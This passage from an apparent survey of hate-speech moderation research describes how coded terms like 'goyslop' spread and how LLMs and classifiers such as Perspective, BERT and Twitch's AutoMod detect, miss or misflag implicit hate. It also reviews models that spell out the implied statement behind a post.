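A coded phrase becomes weaker evidence about its author once more people use it, as with the hiring sentence during the news story. If authors who aren't hostile began using the phrase in the table at a rate of 0.02 instead of 0.001, the insider's estimate would drop from 85% to 22%.

Benzoni (2026), in *Lexical laundering*, documents this kind of spread for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization that studies extremism. The institute searched more than 15 platforms for roughly 1,000 keywords between September 2025 and March 2026, then used an LLM to identify about 305,000 antisemitic posts among the results. The LLM's labels had an F1 of 87 against human-labelled samples. About a quarter of the posts came from the anonymous message board 4chan, but the institute kept only a fifth of what it collected there, so Benzoni estimates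 that 4chan's true share is nearer 60%.

Most new terms die out where somebody coined them. Benzoni describes four stages that the survivors can reach, with a different expression for each:

1. **Contained.** Nearly three-quarters of the uses of one family of antisemitic insults were on 4chan. The insults contain an obvious slur, so people elsewhere couldn't use them and claim to mean something innocent.
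2. **Dormant, then active.** A made-up number that mocks the count of Jews murdered in the Holocaust circulated on forums for years at a steady rate. Its use on X rose sharply from October 2023, as the war in Gaza began.
3. **Mainstream, with the hostile meaning intact.** "Goyslop" joins "goy", a Hebrew and Yiddish word for a non-Jew, to "slop". It comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites weaken the population with processed food.
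4. **Neutral, then hostile again.** The suffix "-maxxing" began on misogynistic forums and became everyday slang for improving something. Extremists now attach it to words of their own.

"Goyslop" appeared almost only on forums through 2023, then surged on X and other platforms in late 2025. Wellness influencers helped spread it, and one used it in 37 videos in six months. Some people still use it to mean that Jews control the food supply, and a few explain this to newcomers. Others just mean junk food or bad television. A candidate for governor of Florida applied the word to school cafeteria meals, claimed ignorance when people asked about it, and then said he had used it because it was funny. He denies being antisemitic, and readers can't tell from the word alone whether he is.

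Insiders sometimes teach new readers a code. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), by Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe, examines the comments under one TikTok video, a Daily Mail clip of Elon Musk's speech at Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration and the arm gesture he made during it. The video had 70 million views and 131,000 comments within days. The researchers collected comments by hand and sorted them into four categories: praise for Musk, responses in other languages, "us versus them" remarks, and far-right codes made of emojis, numbers and symbols. Some commenters explained to others how to use the codes. Because the study covers one video chosen for its popularity, it can't show how common this is, but it does show that people can use a code to recruit others as well as to hide their meaning.

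Outsiders eventually learn what coded words mean. Mendelsohn and colleagues tracked racial dog whistles in a century of speeches to the US Congress. In 1988 the speakers who mentioned Willie Horton were extremely conservative. After critics denounced the advertisement about him, more liberal speakers quickly began using his name, and it stopped working as a dog whistle. The researchers also compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles with more than 1,000 variant forms, and invited the public to add to it because the vocabulary keeps changing.

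*The utility of (political) dogwhistles* treats this life cycle as a trade-off for the user between the benefit of sending the message and the ability to deny it. Once a term is widely listed, denial becomes harder and a new term becomes more attractive. Benzoni concludes that lists can't keep up, and suggests that platforms watch for sudden increases in the use of old forum vocabulary on mainstream sites. His evidence is stronger on how codes spread than on how people replace them, because the search began from keywords that researchers already knew and the study doesn't measure how soon a new term replaces a listed one.

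### How well LLMs recognize and decode terms

Benzoni also expects filters that compare texts by meaning to miss "goyslop", because people use it in ordinary talk about food. *Lexical laundering* reports no test of such filters, but several other studies have tested LLMs on coded language.

Mendelsohn and colleagues first tested GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, by asking it for the hidden meaning of every term in their glossary. They used 12 different prompts, and one of the researchers checked all 5,760 answers. With no help, GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning 8.5% of the time. Hinting that the term "secretly" meant something raised this to 29.6%, defining "dog whistle" raised it to 43.7%, and doing both raised it to 54.3%. GPT-3 did much better on terms from mainstream politics than on internet slang. It could evidently identify more hidden meanings than it gave without help, but a filter has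 to read ordinary posts without any hint that a word is coded.

The researchers also tested Perspective, a Google tool that scores how toxic a text is likely to seem to readers. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from *HateCheck* and filled the gaps with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles. On average, Perspective scored the sentences with dog whistles as less toxic than those with slurs or ordinary group names, even though the rest of each sentence was the same.

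*IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing a term in use helps a great deal. The study used 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums, the misogynistic Incels and the white supremacist Stormfront. Experts in the sociology of these groups judged 3,050 candidate words from each forum and accepted 1,401 from Incels and 399 from Stormfront as the group's own language. Seven LLMs then attempted the same task. The best, Llama 3.3, reached an F1 of 80.0 for Incels and 64.4 for Stormfront. Much of the gap came from Incels users building new words from a few recurring parts. Without those words, the best F1 for Incels was 71.0.

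Llama 3.3 had the harder task of defining terms, and experts checked its definitions. When it received only the term and a definition of in-group language, 44.7% of its answers for Incels were correct. With fuller instructions and ten posts containing the term, 90.3% were correct. The same additions raised accuracy for Stormfront to only 73.5%, probably because its members rely more on acronyms and symbols, which context doesn't explain. Example posts can also mislead the model. One transphobic meme uses the name of a helicopter, but all ten posts the model received were about actual helicopters.

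Developers remove toxic text from the training data so that these models won't produce it, but De Kock and colleagues argue that this may leave the models less able to understand such text. When they trained a smaller classifier further on the forum posts, its F1 for rating how radical a text was rose by up to 5.2 points.

Newer LLMs still make many mistakes when nobody points out the coded term. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) built a test from 7,744 Chinese-language Google Maps reviews of American businesses, 900 of which contained a code. Most of the codes are characters that sound like the intended ones, so they are closer to disguised spelling than to dog whistles. Of the five models tested, DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest F1 score, 78, with 77% precision and 79% recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the coded reviews, but only 67% of the reviews it flagged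 were coded.

Descriptions of how codes work can improve detection. Firoozfar and colleagues tested three LLMs on their 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, with and without the 11-class scheme in the prompt. Each F1 figure below is the average of the scores for coded and uncoded posts.

| Model | F1 without the scheme | F1 with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.6 | 83.0 |
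| DeepSeek V4 | 79.0 | 82.2 |

All three models did worse with two of the four older schemes tested than with no scheme, perhaps because those two left out too many kinds of code. With the new scheme, GPT-5.4's recall in marking the exact coded words rose from 48% to 62%, but its precision fell from 79% to 71%. Even with the new scheme, it was weakest on existing words and signs with a newly agreed meaning, the class closest to dog whistles. It caught 71% of the posts that contained one, compared with 94% of those with altered letters.

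### Algospeak and other harmless codes

A filter that recognized every code still couldn't separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones. Many people use algospeak (substitute words meant to get past moderation algorithms) to talk about things that a platform might hide. "Unalive", for example, lets people, including those who want support, discuss suicide without writing the word. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that citizens use codes to avoid censorship by authoritarian governments and that marginalized groups use them for safety.

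The Google Maps reviewers had more everyday reasons for using code. Some feared that a bad review would bring social pressure or retaliation, so they hid their complaints in text that other Chinese readers could decode but Google's translation would garble. One such warning is "newspaper eat", which in Chinese sounds like "not tasty" spoken quickly. Others used code for fun. The most frequent code in the dataset, with 102 uses, replaces a common grammatical particle with a similar-sounding character to make a sentence sound cute.

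Ordinary uses of the same words cause more false alarms. Benzoni reports that only 30% to 50% of the posts matching the institute's keywords were relevant, even though its researchers had refined the list over years. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most terms in their glossary, such as "bankers" as an antisemitic code, may be used more often in their innocent sense. Some terms come from the targeted group. "Goy" is an everyday word among Jews, so a filter that treated it as a sign of antisemitism would flag Jewish users.

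Codes are also rarer in practice than in these tests. Wan and colleagues first read 5,391 restaurant reviews without searching for codes and found them in 19, or 0.35%. DeepSeek V3.2's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3% of uncoded reviews. At those rates, 10,000 ordinary reviews would include about 35 with codes. The model would find 28 of them and wrongly flag about 310 others, so only about 8% of the reviews it flagged would contain a code. The true figure could be higher, because many uncoded reviews in the test resembled coded ones and were unusually hard to classify.

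Firoozfar and colleagues therefore recommend their method for initial screening, not automatic removal. Another model or a reviewer would then have to judge each post's target, context and possible harm. The researchers have not yet tested this second step.

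## What word lists and trained classifiers catch and miss

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) gives the tweet "POC need us and not the other way around" as an example of implicit hate that the paper's best classifier missed. "POC" stands for people of color, and "us" here means white people. The words state only that one group depends on another. Many readers rank people who need help below people who give it, so they take the tweet to mean that people of color are inferior.

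With both groups named, the sentence becomes "Black people need white people, not the other way around." It contains no slur, swear word or coded term. The three main kinds of filter that came before LLMs each process it differently.

### One sentence, three filters

A word list is the simplest filter. Software checks each word in the post against a list of banned terms. Here it finds no match and lets the post through.

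A word-count classifier reduces a post to a count of each word in it. For this sentence, the counts are two for "people", one for each of eight other words, and zero for the rest of the vocabulary. Training gives each word a weight, usually positive if the word is more common in the hateful examples than in the harmless ones. To score a post, the software multiplies each count by its weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total *x* into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*). In this invented example, the constant is −2.5 and the weights are 0.6 for "black", 0.5 for "white", 0.2 for "people", 4.0 for a slur and zero for everything else.

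| Sentence | Total | Probability of hate |
|---|---|---|
| Black people need white people, not the other way around | −2.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 + (2 × 0.2) = −1.0 | 27% |
| White people need black people, not the other way around | −1.0 | 27% |
| Black people and white people sang in the choir | −1.0 | 27% |
| The first sentence with a slur added | −1.0 + 4.0 = 3.0 | 95% |

The first two sentences reverse who needs whom, but they get the same score because they contain the same words. The sentence about the choir gets that score too, so any threshold low enough to catch the hateful sentence would also flag the harmless one. A classifier that counts pairs of neighboring words could tell the first two apart, because only the first contains "need white", but only if that pair occurred often enough in the training data to get a useful weight.

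BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, takes word order into account. It first learns general patterns of language by predicting missing words in a large body of text. Researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on posts labelled hateful or harmless. The model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts each list according to the other words in the post and their order, so "need" gets different numbers depending on which group comes before it and which comes after. A final step converts these numbers into a probability that the post is hateful.

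BERT can therefore represent that black people are the dependants in this sentence. But the input doesn't include the social assumption that dependants are inferior, or the fact that a hate group posted the tweet. The model may have learned the assumption in its earlier training, but it won't necessarily use it. Fine-tuning favors whatever best predicts the labels, and many datasets contain a clue that is much easier to use.

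### How the training data makes slurs the signal

Researchers have trouble finding enough examples of hate speech. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 tweets, drawn at random from those posted on 21 September 2022 in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. At that rate, finding 1,000 hateful tweets would mean reading about 143,000. Many researchers have instead searched for posts that contain slurs or other offensive terms, and labelled those.

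The widely used Davidson dataset began with a search for terms from a lexicon of slurs. *Hidden behind the obvious* reports that only 22 of the dataset's 1,430 hateful tweets contain no slur or profanity. A classifier trained on it therefore has almost no examples of implicit hate to learn from.

Another dataset, known as Founta, has 99,996 tweets and far more variety. Annotators judged 83% of the tweets with a slur or profanity to be hateful or offensive, compared with 8% of the others, so a rule that flagged only the tweets with such a word would be right about 89% of the time. A classifier can therefore do well on this dataset without learning anything about what the posts mean. The rule would miss the 5,687 hateful or offensive tweets that contain no slur or profanity.

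*Hidden behind the obvious* reports that a classifier's F1 score commonly drops by 20 to 40 points when researchers test it on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that published scores were much higher than classifiers would get in realistic conditions, especially on datasets with more implicit abuse. Classifiers also learned accidental associations from how researchers had collected the posts, such as one between sports and abuse.

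Collecting training data by searching for slurs also affects whose speech the classifier learns to treat as abusive. Some terms in the lexicon behind the Davidson dataset are common in African-American English and appear on Twitter more often than the other terms, so the search collected a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found substantial racial bias in every dataset it tested. The paper advised against using these datasets to enforce rules against real users.

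Researchers still give implicit hate limited attention. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarizes a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies published between 2017 and 2025. More than half used LLMs or other transformer models, such as BERT, but only 17 fully addressed implicit hate. Twenty fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias.

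### The Implicit Hate Corpus

ElSherief and colleagues started the Implicit Hate Corpus with 4.7 million tweets that prominent American hate groups had posted or shared between 2015 and 2017. The groups included white nationalists, black separatists, neo-Nazis and anti-Muslim organizations. The researchers selected tweets with words typical of each ideology. They then removed any that HateSonar, an older classifier, rated as offensive or that contained a term from either of two lists of slurs and swear words, so the remaining tweets had, in effect, already passed a word list.

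Three crowd workers judged whether each tweet was explicitly hateful, implicitly hateful or not hateful. All three agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets, although at least two agreed on 95.3%. The majority label therefore often differs from one worker's judgment, and some of a classifier's "errors" match the label that worker chose.

Trained research assistants then sorted the implicitly hateful tweets into six categories. The last column shows how often the best classifier labelled tweets from each category as not hateful.

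| Category | Typical content | Share of implicit hate | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | White people are the real victims of racism | 24.2% | 29.6% |
| Incitement | Praise for a hate group or its power | 20.0% | 36.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Links between a group and crime or terrorism, Holocaust denial | 17.9% | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | One group is worth less than another | 13.6% | 12.3% |
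| Irony | Sarcasm or jokes that demean a group | 12.6% | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | Calls to take away a group's rights or opportunities | 10.5% | 5.5% |

The low figures for irony and threats may be misleading. The researchers at first found only 134 ironic tweets and 57 threats, so they added hundreds more, partly by using a BERT classifier to pick out likely candidates. They note that tweets found this way may be easier for a classifier to recognize.

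In the main test, filters had to distinguish implicit hate from harmless tweets. Perspective had an F1 of 55.2, the best word-count classifier 64.4 and a fine-tuned BERT 68.9. A BERT that also trained on examples reworded by machine translation did best, with an F1 of 70.4, 67.8% precision, 73.2% recall and 77.5% accuracy. Adding information from two knowledge databases about the people, groups and concepts in a tweet did not help.

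We can use these three percentages to calculate *H*, the number of hateful tweets per 1,000 test tweets.

1. With 73.2% recall, the classifier catches 0.732*H* tweets and misses 0.268*H*.
2. With 67.8% precision, every 678 correct flags come with 322 false alarms, so there are 0.732*H* × 322 ÷ 678 = 0.348*H* false alarms.
3. The misses and false alarms add up to 0.616*H*. With 77.5% accuracy, there are 225 errors per 1,000 tweets, so *H* is about 365.
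4. The false alarms therefore number about 127 among 635 harmless tweets, or 20%.

Because 36.5% of the tweets were hateful, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 53.5, and one that flagged nothing would be right 63.5% of the time. Perspective's F1 of 55.2 and accuracy of 63.7% are barely better. Perspective was at a disadvantage because the researchers had removed the tweets with slurs and swear words, which it is best at catching, and because BERT had been trained on tweets from the same collection. Still, the result suggests that Perspective could barely distinguish hateful tweets from others when they lacked obvious words.

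ElSherief and colleagues also examined 100 of the best classifier's misses. Some had more than one cause.

| Cause | Misses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How the tweet presents a person or group | 25 | The headline "three Muslims convicted" |
| An unstated link between two parts of a sentence | 19 | "I like him and he's white" |
| Colloquial or idiomatic wording | 17 | "infrastructure is the white man's game" |
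| Coded symbols | 15 | A hashtag that abbreviates a white supremacist slogan |
| Irony | 15 | "hey kids, wanna replace white people" |
| Assumptions about society | 11 | "POC need us and not the other way around" |
| Metaphor | 7 | An animal metaphor for a mixed-race future |

Only 15 of the misses contained a coded symbol, so even a complete and current glossary would not explain most of them. Readers of "I like him and he's white" infer the connection themselves, as they did with the Italian speaker's remarks about Mario Monti's government. The researchers also trained models to write out such implied statements to explain a flag to a moderator.

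### Group names as a false signal

Many of the same classifier's false alarms were tweets that mentioned groups such as Jewish or black people. The names of these groups appear so often in hateful training examples that a classifier can treat them as evidence of hate, an error known as identity-term bias. In the invented word-count example, this bias gives "black" a positive weight and makes the choir sentence score as high as the hateful one.

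Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, found in its own early tests that the tool scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw published this failure and later held a public competition to reduce it, which is rare for a commercial provider.

*Lost in Moderation*, a 2024 audit of five commercial filters, found that they frequently relied on words such as "black" when scoring text. The researchers replaced one group's name with another's in otherwise identical sentences and estimated how much each word contributed to the score. The worst case was a test of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them hateful. Google's general text moderation service, which is separate from Perspective, flagged 385 of them, so it caught nearly all the hateful statements but also flagged nearly all the non-hateful ones.

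Perspective had the opposite problem on the same dataset, ToxiGen, which consists mostly of machine-written implicit hate and harmless statements about the same groups. It flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. On a dataset of longer, explicitly hateful comments, it missed 20.9%.

Part of this difference came from the threshold. Given one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen statement picked at random, Perspective would score the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. Its scores therefore partly separated the two groups, but many hateful statements still fell below the threshold.

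### The same classifier among a million posts

Hateful posts are much rarer on a platform than in these tests, so false alarms outnumber correct flags, as they did with the coded restaurant reviews. If 1% of a million posts are hateful, the best classifier from *Latent Hatred*, with 73.2% recall, would catch 7,320 of the 10,000 hateful posts. It would also wrongly flag 20% of the 990,000 harmless posts, or about 198,000, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct.

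Precision falls from 67.8% to under 4% even though the classifier is no worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.7%.

This calculation assumes that the error rates from the test carry over to ordinary posts. The false alarm rate may well be lower, because most of the harmless tweets in the test came from hate groups' accounts and covered their favorite topics, which makes them harder to recognize as harmless than most people's tweets about lunch or football. Recall may also be lower, because people outside these groups express hate differently and direct it at other targets.

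In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues tested filters on a random sample of real tweets, though the hate in it was explicit as well as implicit. They used average precision, which summarizes a filter's precision across different levels of recall. For hate speech in English, Perspective scored 95.1% on the test posts in *HateCheck*, 58.9% on existing research datasets and 10.1% on the random sample. Much of that drop occurred because only 0.4% of the English tweets were hateful, and average precision tends to be lower when the target is rare. The filters also had trouble telling hate from ordinary rudeness, which was between 2.5 and 19 times as common, depending on the language or country. Political and gender-based hate were overrepresented among the misses, and political hate was also scarcer in most research datasets than on Twitter.

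Reviewers using the best public filter for each language or country would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. In English, that was 5.1 million tweets a day. On average, 0.7% of tweets are hateful, or 7,000 in a million. If reviewers read 100,000 of that million to find 80% of the hateful ones, they would find 5,600, and about 94 of every 100 tweets they read would not be hateful. The example of the invented million posts is therefore roughly realistic, although its classifier would send reviewers about twice as many posts. Platforms may do better with their private filters, which can also use information such as an account's history and the rest of the conversation.

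### An audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Outsiders can rarely test a platform's own filter, but they can test the one on Twitch, a live-streaming site. Streamers can turn on AutoMod, a machine-learning filter that holds back suspicious chat messages, and adjust how strict it is. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues set up streams that only they could see and used chatbots to post more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets. They set all the filters for discrimination and slurs to the strictest level and recorded which messages appeared.

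| Dataset | Content | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Real social media posts | 19% | 91% |
| DynaHate | Posts that people wrote to fool classifiers | 41% | 59% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written, mostly implicit hate | 7% | 98% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Mostly tweets from hate groups | 6% | 97% |
| All four | | 22% | 84% |

The 19% in the first row is striking because the researchers counted a post in that dataset as hateful only if every annotator found it offensive. Stricter settings hardly helped. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, AutoMod blocked 5.3% of hateful tweets at its lowest active level and 6.4% at its highest.

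The researchers suspected that AutoMod was mainly reacting to offensive words. They used an LLM to look for swear words in the hateful messages AutoMod had missed, and found none in 89.8% of them. In DynaHate, where false alarms were most common, about 73% of the wrongly blocked messages contained profanity.

A more direct test used 110 offensive posts without slurs that AutoMod had let through. The researchers replaced the name of the group in each post with a slur for the same group and left the rest unchanged. AutoMod's recall rose from zero to 100%. Twitch bans hateful slurs, so blocking the new versions was correct, but the originals already expressed contempt for the same people. Twitch appears to remove some slurs before messages reach AutoMod, so a plain word list may have stopped some of the new versions.

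That earlier step protects some groups more than others. With AutoMod's filter for race, ethnicity and religion turned off, that step accounted for 37.4% of the hate against black people that Twitch caught in two of the datasets, compared with 8.6% for hate against Muslims and 6.1% for hate against Jews. The researchers attribute the gap to one notorious slur against black people, which was by far the most common word in the removed messages.

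AutoMod also blocked harmless uses of sensitive words, although Twitch's rules allow people to use such words in an empowering way when the intent is clear. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences with them, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way." AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at the "Some Filtering" setting and 98.5% at the maximum, so it rarely allowed a message containing one of these phrases, even in a supportive context. Because the phrases were chosen for being sensitive, these figures don't measure how often AutoMod blocks harmless messages in general. The table gives a better idea of that.

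Twitch's AutoMod did not take the conversation into account. Researchers posted 100 hateful messages, and it blocked 35. When they posted the same messages again with 100 harmless ones mixed in, it blocked the same 35. LLMs given Twitch's written rules classified single messages better than AutoMod did.

### What is replacing Perspective

Perspective is still running in December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day and explains that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests to use Perspective after February and is not helping users move to another service.

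In 2021, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate comments. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that use or study it. Its design helps explain its record on implied harm. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, and a polite insinuation may not seem rude. Perspective also scores each text without information about who wrote it, whom it targets or what came before. Even so, it did better on the *HateDay* tweets than the other public models in seven of the eight languages.

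The closure also makes older results harder to check. Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without giving users a way to select an earlier version. When researchers rescored one set of texts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. After December, nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective tests in *Latent Hatred* or *Lost in Moderation*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare new filters with it.

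No single tool has replaced Perspective. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories, but it can change the underlying model, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

Other users are turning to general LLMs. In a support thread titled *Discourse Google Perspective API*, the company that makes the Discourse forum software says its customers now use an LLM feature they can adapt to each community. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two LLMs built for moderation, also let users write their own policy. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement on a fixed definition of toxicity, but whoever writes the policy decides what counts as harm. Users would also have to record every change to the policy's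 wording, because a change can alter the verdict on the same post.

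## Models that write out the implied statement

A filter that misses "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" might still catch "women are less qualified", because the second sentence is openly contemptuous. Several research groups have built systems that use this difference. A model writes out the implied statement, then a classifier or a reviewer judges it together with the original post. The reviewer gets a specific claim to accept or reject instead of only a score. ElSherief and colleagues suggest that platforms could also show authors what a post implies before they publish it, so they can reconsider.

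Writing out the implied statement then becomes the hard part. If the model writes the wrong statement, the reviewer may be right to condemn it even though the post never implied it.

### Social Bias Frames

Sap and colleagues designed a form with seven fields, which they call a frame. Five fields are multiple choice and two are free text. For the hiring sentence, a completed frame might look like this:

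| Field | Possible answers | Hiring sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Could the post offend anyone? | Yes, maybe, no | Yes |
| Did the author intend to offend? | Yes, probably, probably not, no | Probably not |
| Is it lewd? | Yes, maybe, no | No |
| Does it target a group? | Yes, no | Yes |
| Which group? | Free text | Women |
| What does it imply about them? | Free text | Are less qualified |
| Does the author belong to the group? | Yes, maybe, no | Maybe |

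The two free-text answers come from Sap and colleagues, and the others are illustrative. Because intent is a separate question, an annotator can mark a thoughtless slight as offensive without accusing the writer of malice.

The researchers gathered 44,671 posts from Reddit joke forums, a collection of subtle slights, older Twitter datasets and hate communities such as Stormfront. Three crowd workers completed the form for each post. Those who found a post inoffensive skipped the questions about groups, and the rest named each group and wrote two to four stereotypes about it. The resulting Social Bias Inference Corpus, which the Twitch audit also used, has about 34,000 pairings of a group with an implied statement. Pairs of workers agreed on whether a post was offensive 76% of the time.

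Sap and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to read a post and generate the whole frame. On new posts, its F1 was 79 for offensiveness and 70 for whether the post targeted a group, but its implied statements were often wrong. One tweet described the election Hamas won in Gaza as "one man, one vote, one time". Annotators took it to imply that Muslims are authoritarian, while the model wrote that Muslims are terrorists. The tweet did call Hamas a terrorist group, but its complaint was about elections. The model did best when the implied statement repeated words from the post, which is when a reviewer needs the least help.

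The annotators' answers can be questionable too. In another post, someone called all-female casts annoying, then admitted to never having noticed the hundreds of films with no female characters. The annotators' answers included "women aren't good actors", but many readers would take the post as mocking people who complain about all-female casts. The model left the group and the implied statement blank, which counts as a miss when compared with the annotators' answers.

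### Why shared words are a poor test

ElSherief and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets in their corpus. Two annotators wrote each tweet's target and implied statement, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on three-quarters of the tweets. They tested it on an unseen eighth and scored its output with BLEU and ROUGE-L. BLEU counts the short runs of words that two texts share, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both share in the same order.

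The best version had a BLEU score of 83.9 out of 100 for the target and 75.3 for the implied statement when the researchers compared its output with the closer of the two annotators' answers. When they averaged over both annotators, the scores dropped to 61.3 and 58.9, so the scores depend heavily on whose wording is the standard.

In the invented example below, an annotator has written "women are less qualified" and three models have each produced an answer. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the annotator's statement, though not necessarily side by side. It divides the length of that series by the number of words in the answer and by the number in the statement, then takes the harmonic mean of the two results.

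| Model's answer | Longest shared series | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicants fall short of the requirements | None | 0 |
| Women are less intelligent | Women are less | 75 |
| Women are more qualified | Women are qualified | 75 |

The first answer is nearly right but scores 0. The second substitutes a different stereotype and the third reverses the meaning, yet both score 75.

ElSherief and colleagues argue that their scores may be too low. For one tweet, GPT-2 wrote "non-white people are inferior" and the annotator wrote "white people are superior to other races", which mean much the same thing. But the scores can also be too high, because the annotators' answers follow a fixed pattern of a group's name and a short claim, so even a wrong answer is likely to share some words with them. The researchers are also generous in judging what matches. For a tweet predicting that white people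 would soon be a minority everywhere, GPT-2 wrote "whites have been driven out of the country" and the annotator wrote "minorities want to take over the world". ElSherief and colleagues count these as aligned, but a reviewer who saw only GPT-2's version would think the tweet targeted white people.

Some newer studies compare meanings instead of words. *HateMirage* (2026) used a model that converts sentences into lists of numbers to measure how close GPT-4's explanations of 500 posts were to ones trained annotators had written independently. Their descriptions of the target were more than 90% similar in 208 cases, compared with 7 for the author's intent and none for the wider implication. Implications below that threshold aren't necessarily wrong, since readers can reasonably differ. Showing people the statement and asking whether it fits is a more direct test.

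### Adding the speaker and the setting

"Your English is very good" is a compliment when a language teacher says it to a student, but when a white man says it to a non-white colleague, it can imply that people who look like the colleague aren't native speakers. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the model the statement along with a short description of the situation, the speaker and the listener. The model then describes the speaker's intent, the target group, the difference in power, the implied meaning, the target's emotional reaction, the longer-term effect on the target's thinking or behavior, and the type of offense. The implied meaning here is close to what the listener or the target would understand, which may differ from what the speaker intended.

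No large collection paired offensive statements with their settings, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 invent settings for machine-written statements and then write the explanations. This produced 32,582 frames. Three people checked each of 567 explanations, and at least two judged the explanation likely in 97% of cases. The researchers then used the frames to train smaller models. The three judges unanimously accepted 75% of the explanations from a model that received the setting, compared with 67% from one that never received it.

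A harder test used 172 remarks, each with one setting that made it offensive and one that made it harmless. "Can you hear me?" is harmless on a bad phone line but not when a male manager says it to a female subordinate across a meeting table. A model given only the remark has to give the same answer both times, so it can't score above 50%. Even with the setting, GPT-3.5 scored only 55%. It caught 99% of the offensive uses but correctly labeled only about 19 of the 172 harmless ones. The largest of the trained models scored 71% and correctly labeled about 80 of the harmless uses.

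These settings were also unusually informative because each named the people's roles, and often their race or sex, which a platform may not know. Zhou and colleagues chose not to infer real authors' demographics for ethical reasons, and a platform that guessed them would add a new source of error.

### Lists of plausible propositions

Hoyle, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Decompositions of Implicit Content Enable Better Text Representations*, drop the form altogether and don't ask about offense. An LLM lists several short propositions that a text communicates. For "Build the wall!", the list might include "a US border wall will reduce border crossings" and "illegal immigration should be stopped". These can both be part of what the author means, so they aren't rival readings. The method has five steps:

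1. Pick a few texts at random from the collection.
2. Write out by hand what each one communicates, explicitly and implicitly.
3. Give an LLM these examples, and instruct it to list short, independent statements in simple sentences, including inferences about the author's perspective.
4. Have people check a random sample of the results.
5. Analyze the propositions together with the original texts or in place of them.

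For the fourth step, 80 crowd workers rated propositions from five datasets and found 85% to 93% of them at least "probably" reasonable. But they thought only 40% of the implicit propositions added anything to the text. Some propositions therefore got high ratings because they repeated what the author had already said.

Hoyle and colleagues applied the method to public comments on COVID-19 vaccines for children. When they grouped the propositions instead of the comments, they got more distinct themes, such as a preference for natural immunity, which other researchers had found independently by reading similar material. They didn't test the method on moderation. A few bad propositions among 28,000 hardly change a list of themes, but a moderator may remove a post because of a single one. The researchers say the method might introduce harmful propositions that weren't in the original text, and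 that this still needs study.

### Prompts that guide an LLM through the inference

More recent systems prompt a model instead of training it on thousands of completed forms. Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024), in *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, treat a misogynous comment as an argument with a missing premise. They call this premise a "warrant", the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for what connects a reason to a claim. In the hiring sentence, the warrant "women are less qualified" connects hiring more women to lower standards.

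The researchers collected 1,120 Italian Facebook comments and took 2,409 English posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and the Implicit Hate Corpus. All were misogynous but contained no obvious slurs. The researchers gave two small LLMs, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, a few worked examples and one of three instructions. The table gives the percentage of comments that each LLM recognized as misogynous.

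| Instruction | Llama, Italian | Llama, English | Mistral, Italian | Mistral, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give only a verdict | 73.8 | 71.9 | 25.9 | 41.6 |
| First write the implied assumption | 48.0 | 61.6 | 46.1 | 68.5 |
| First write the claim and its warrant | 72.5 | 59.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |

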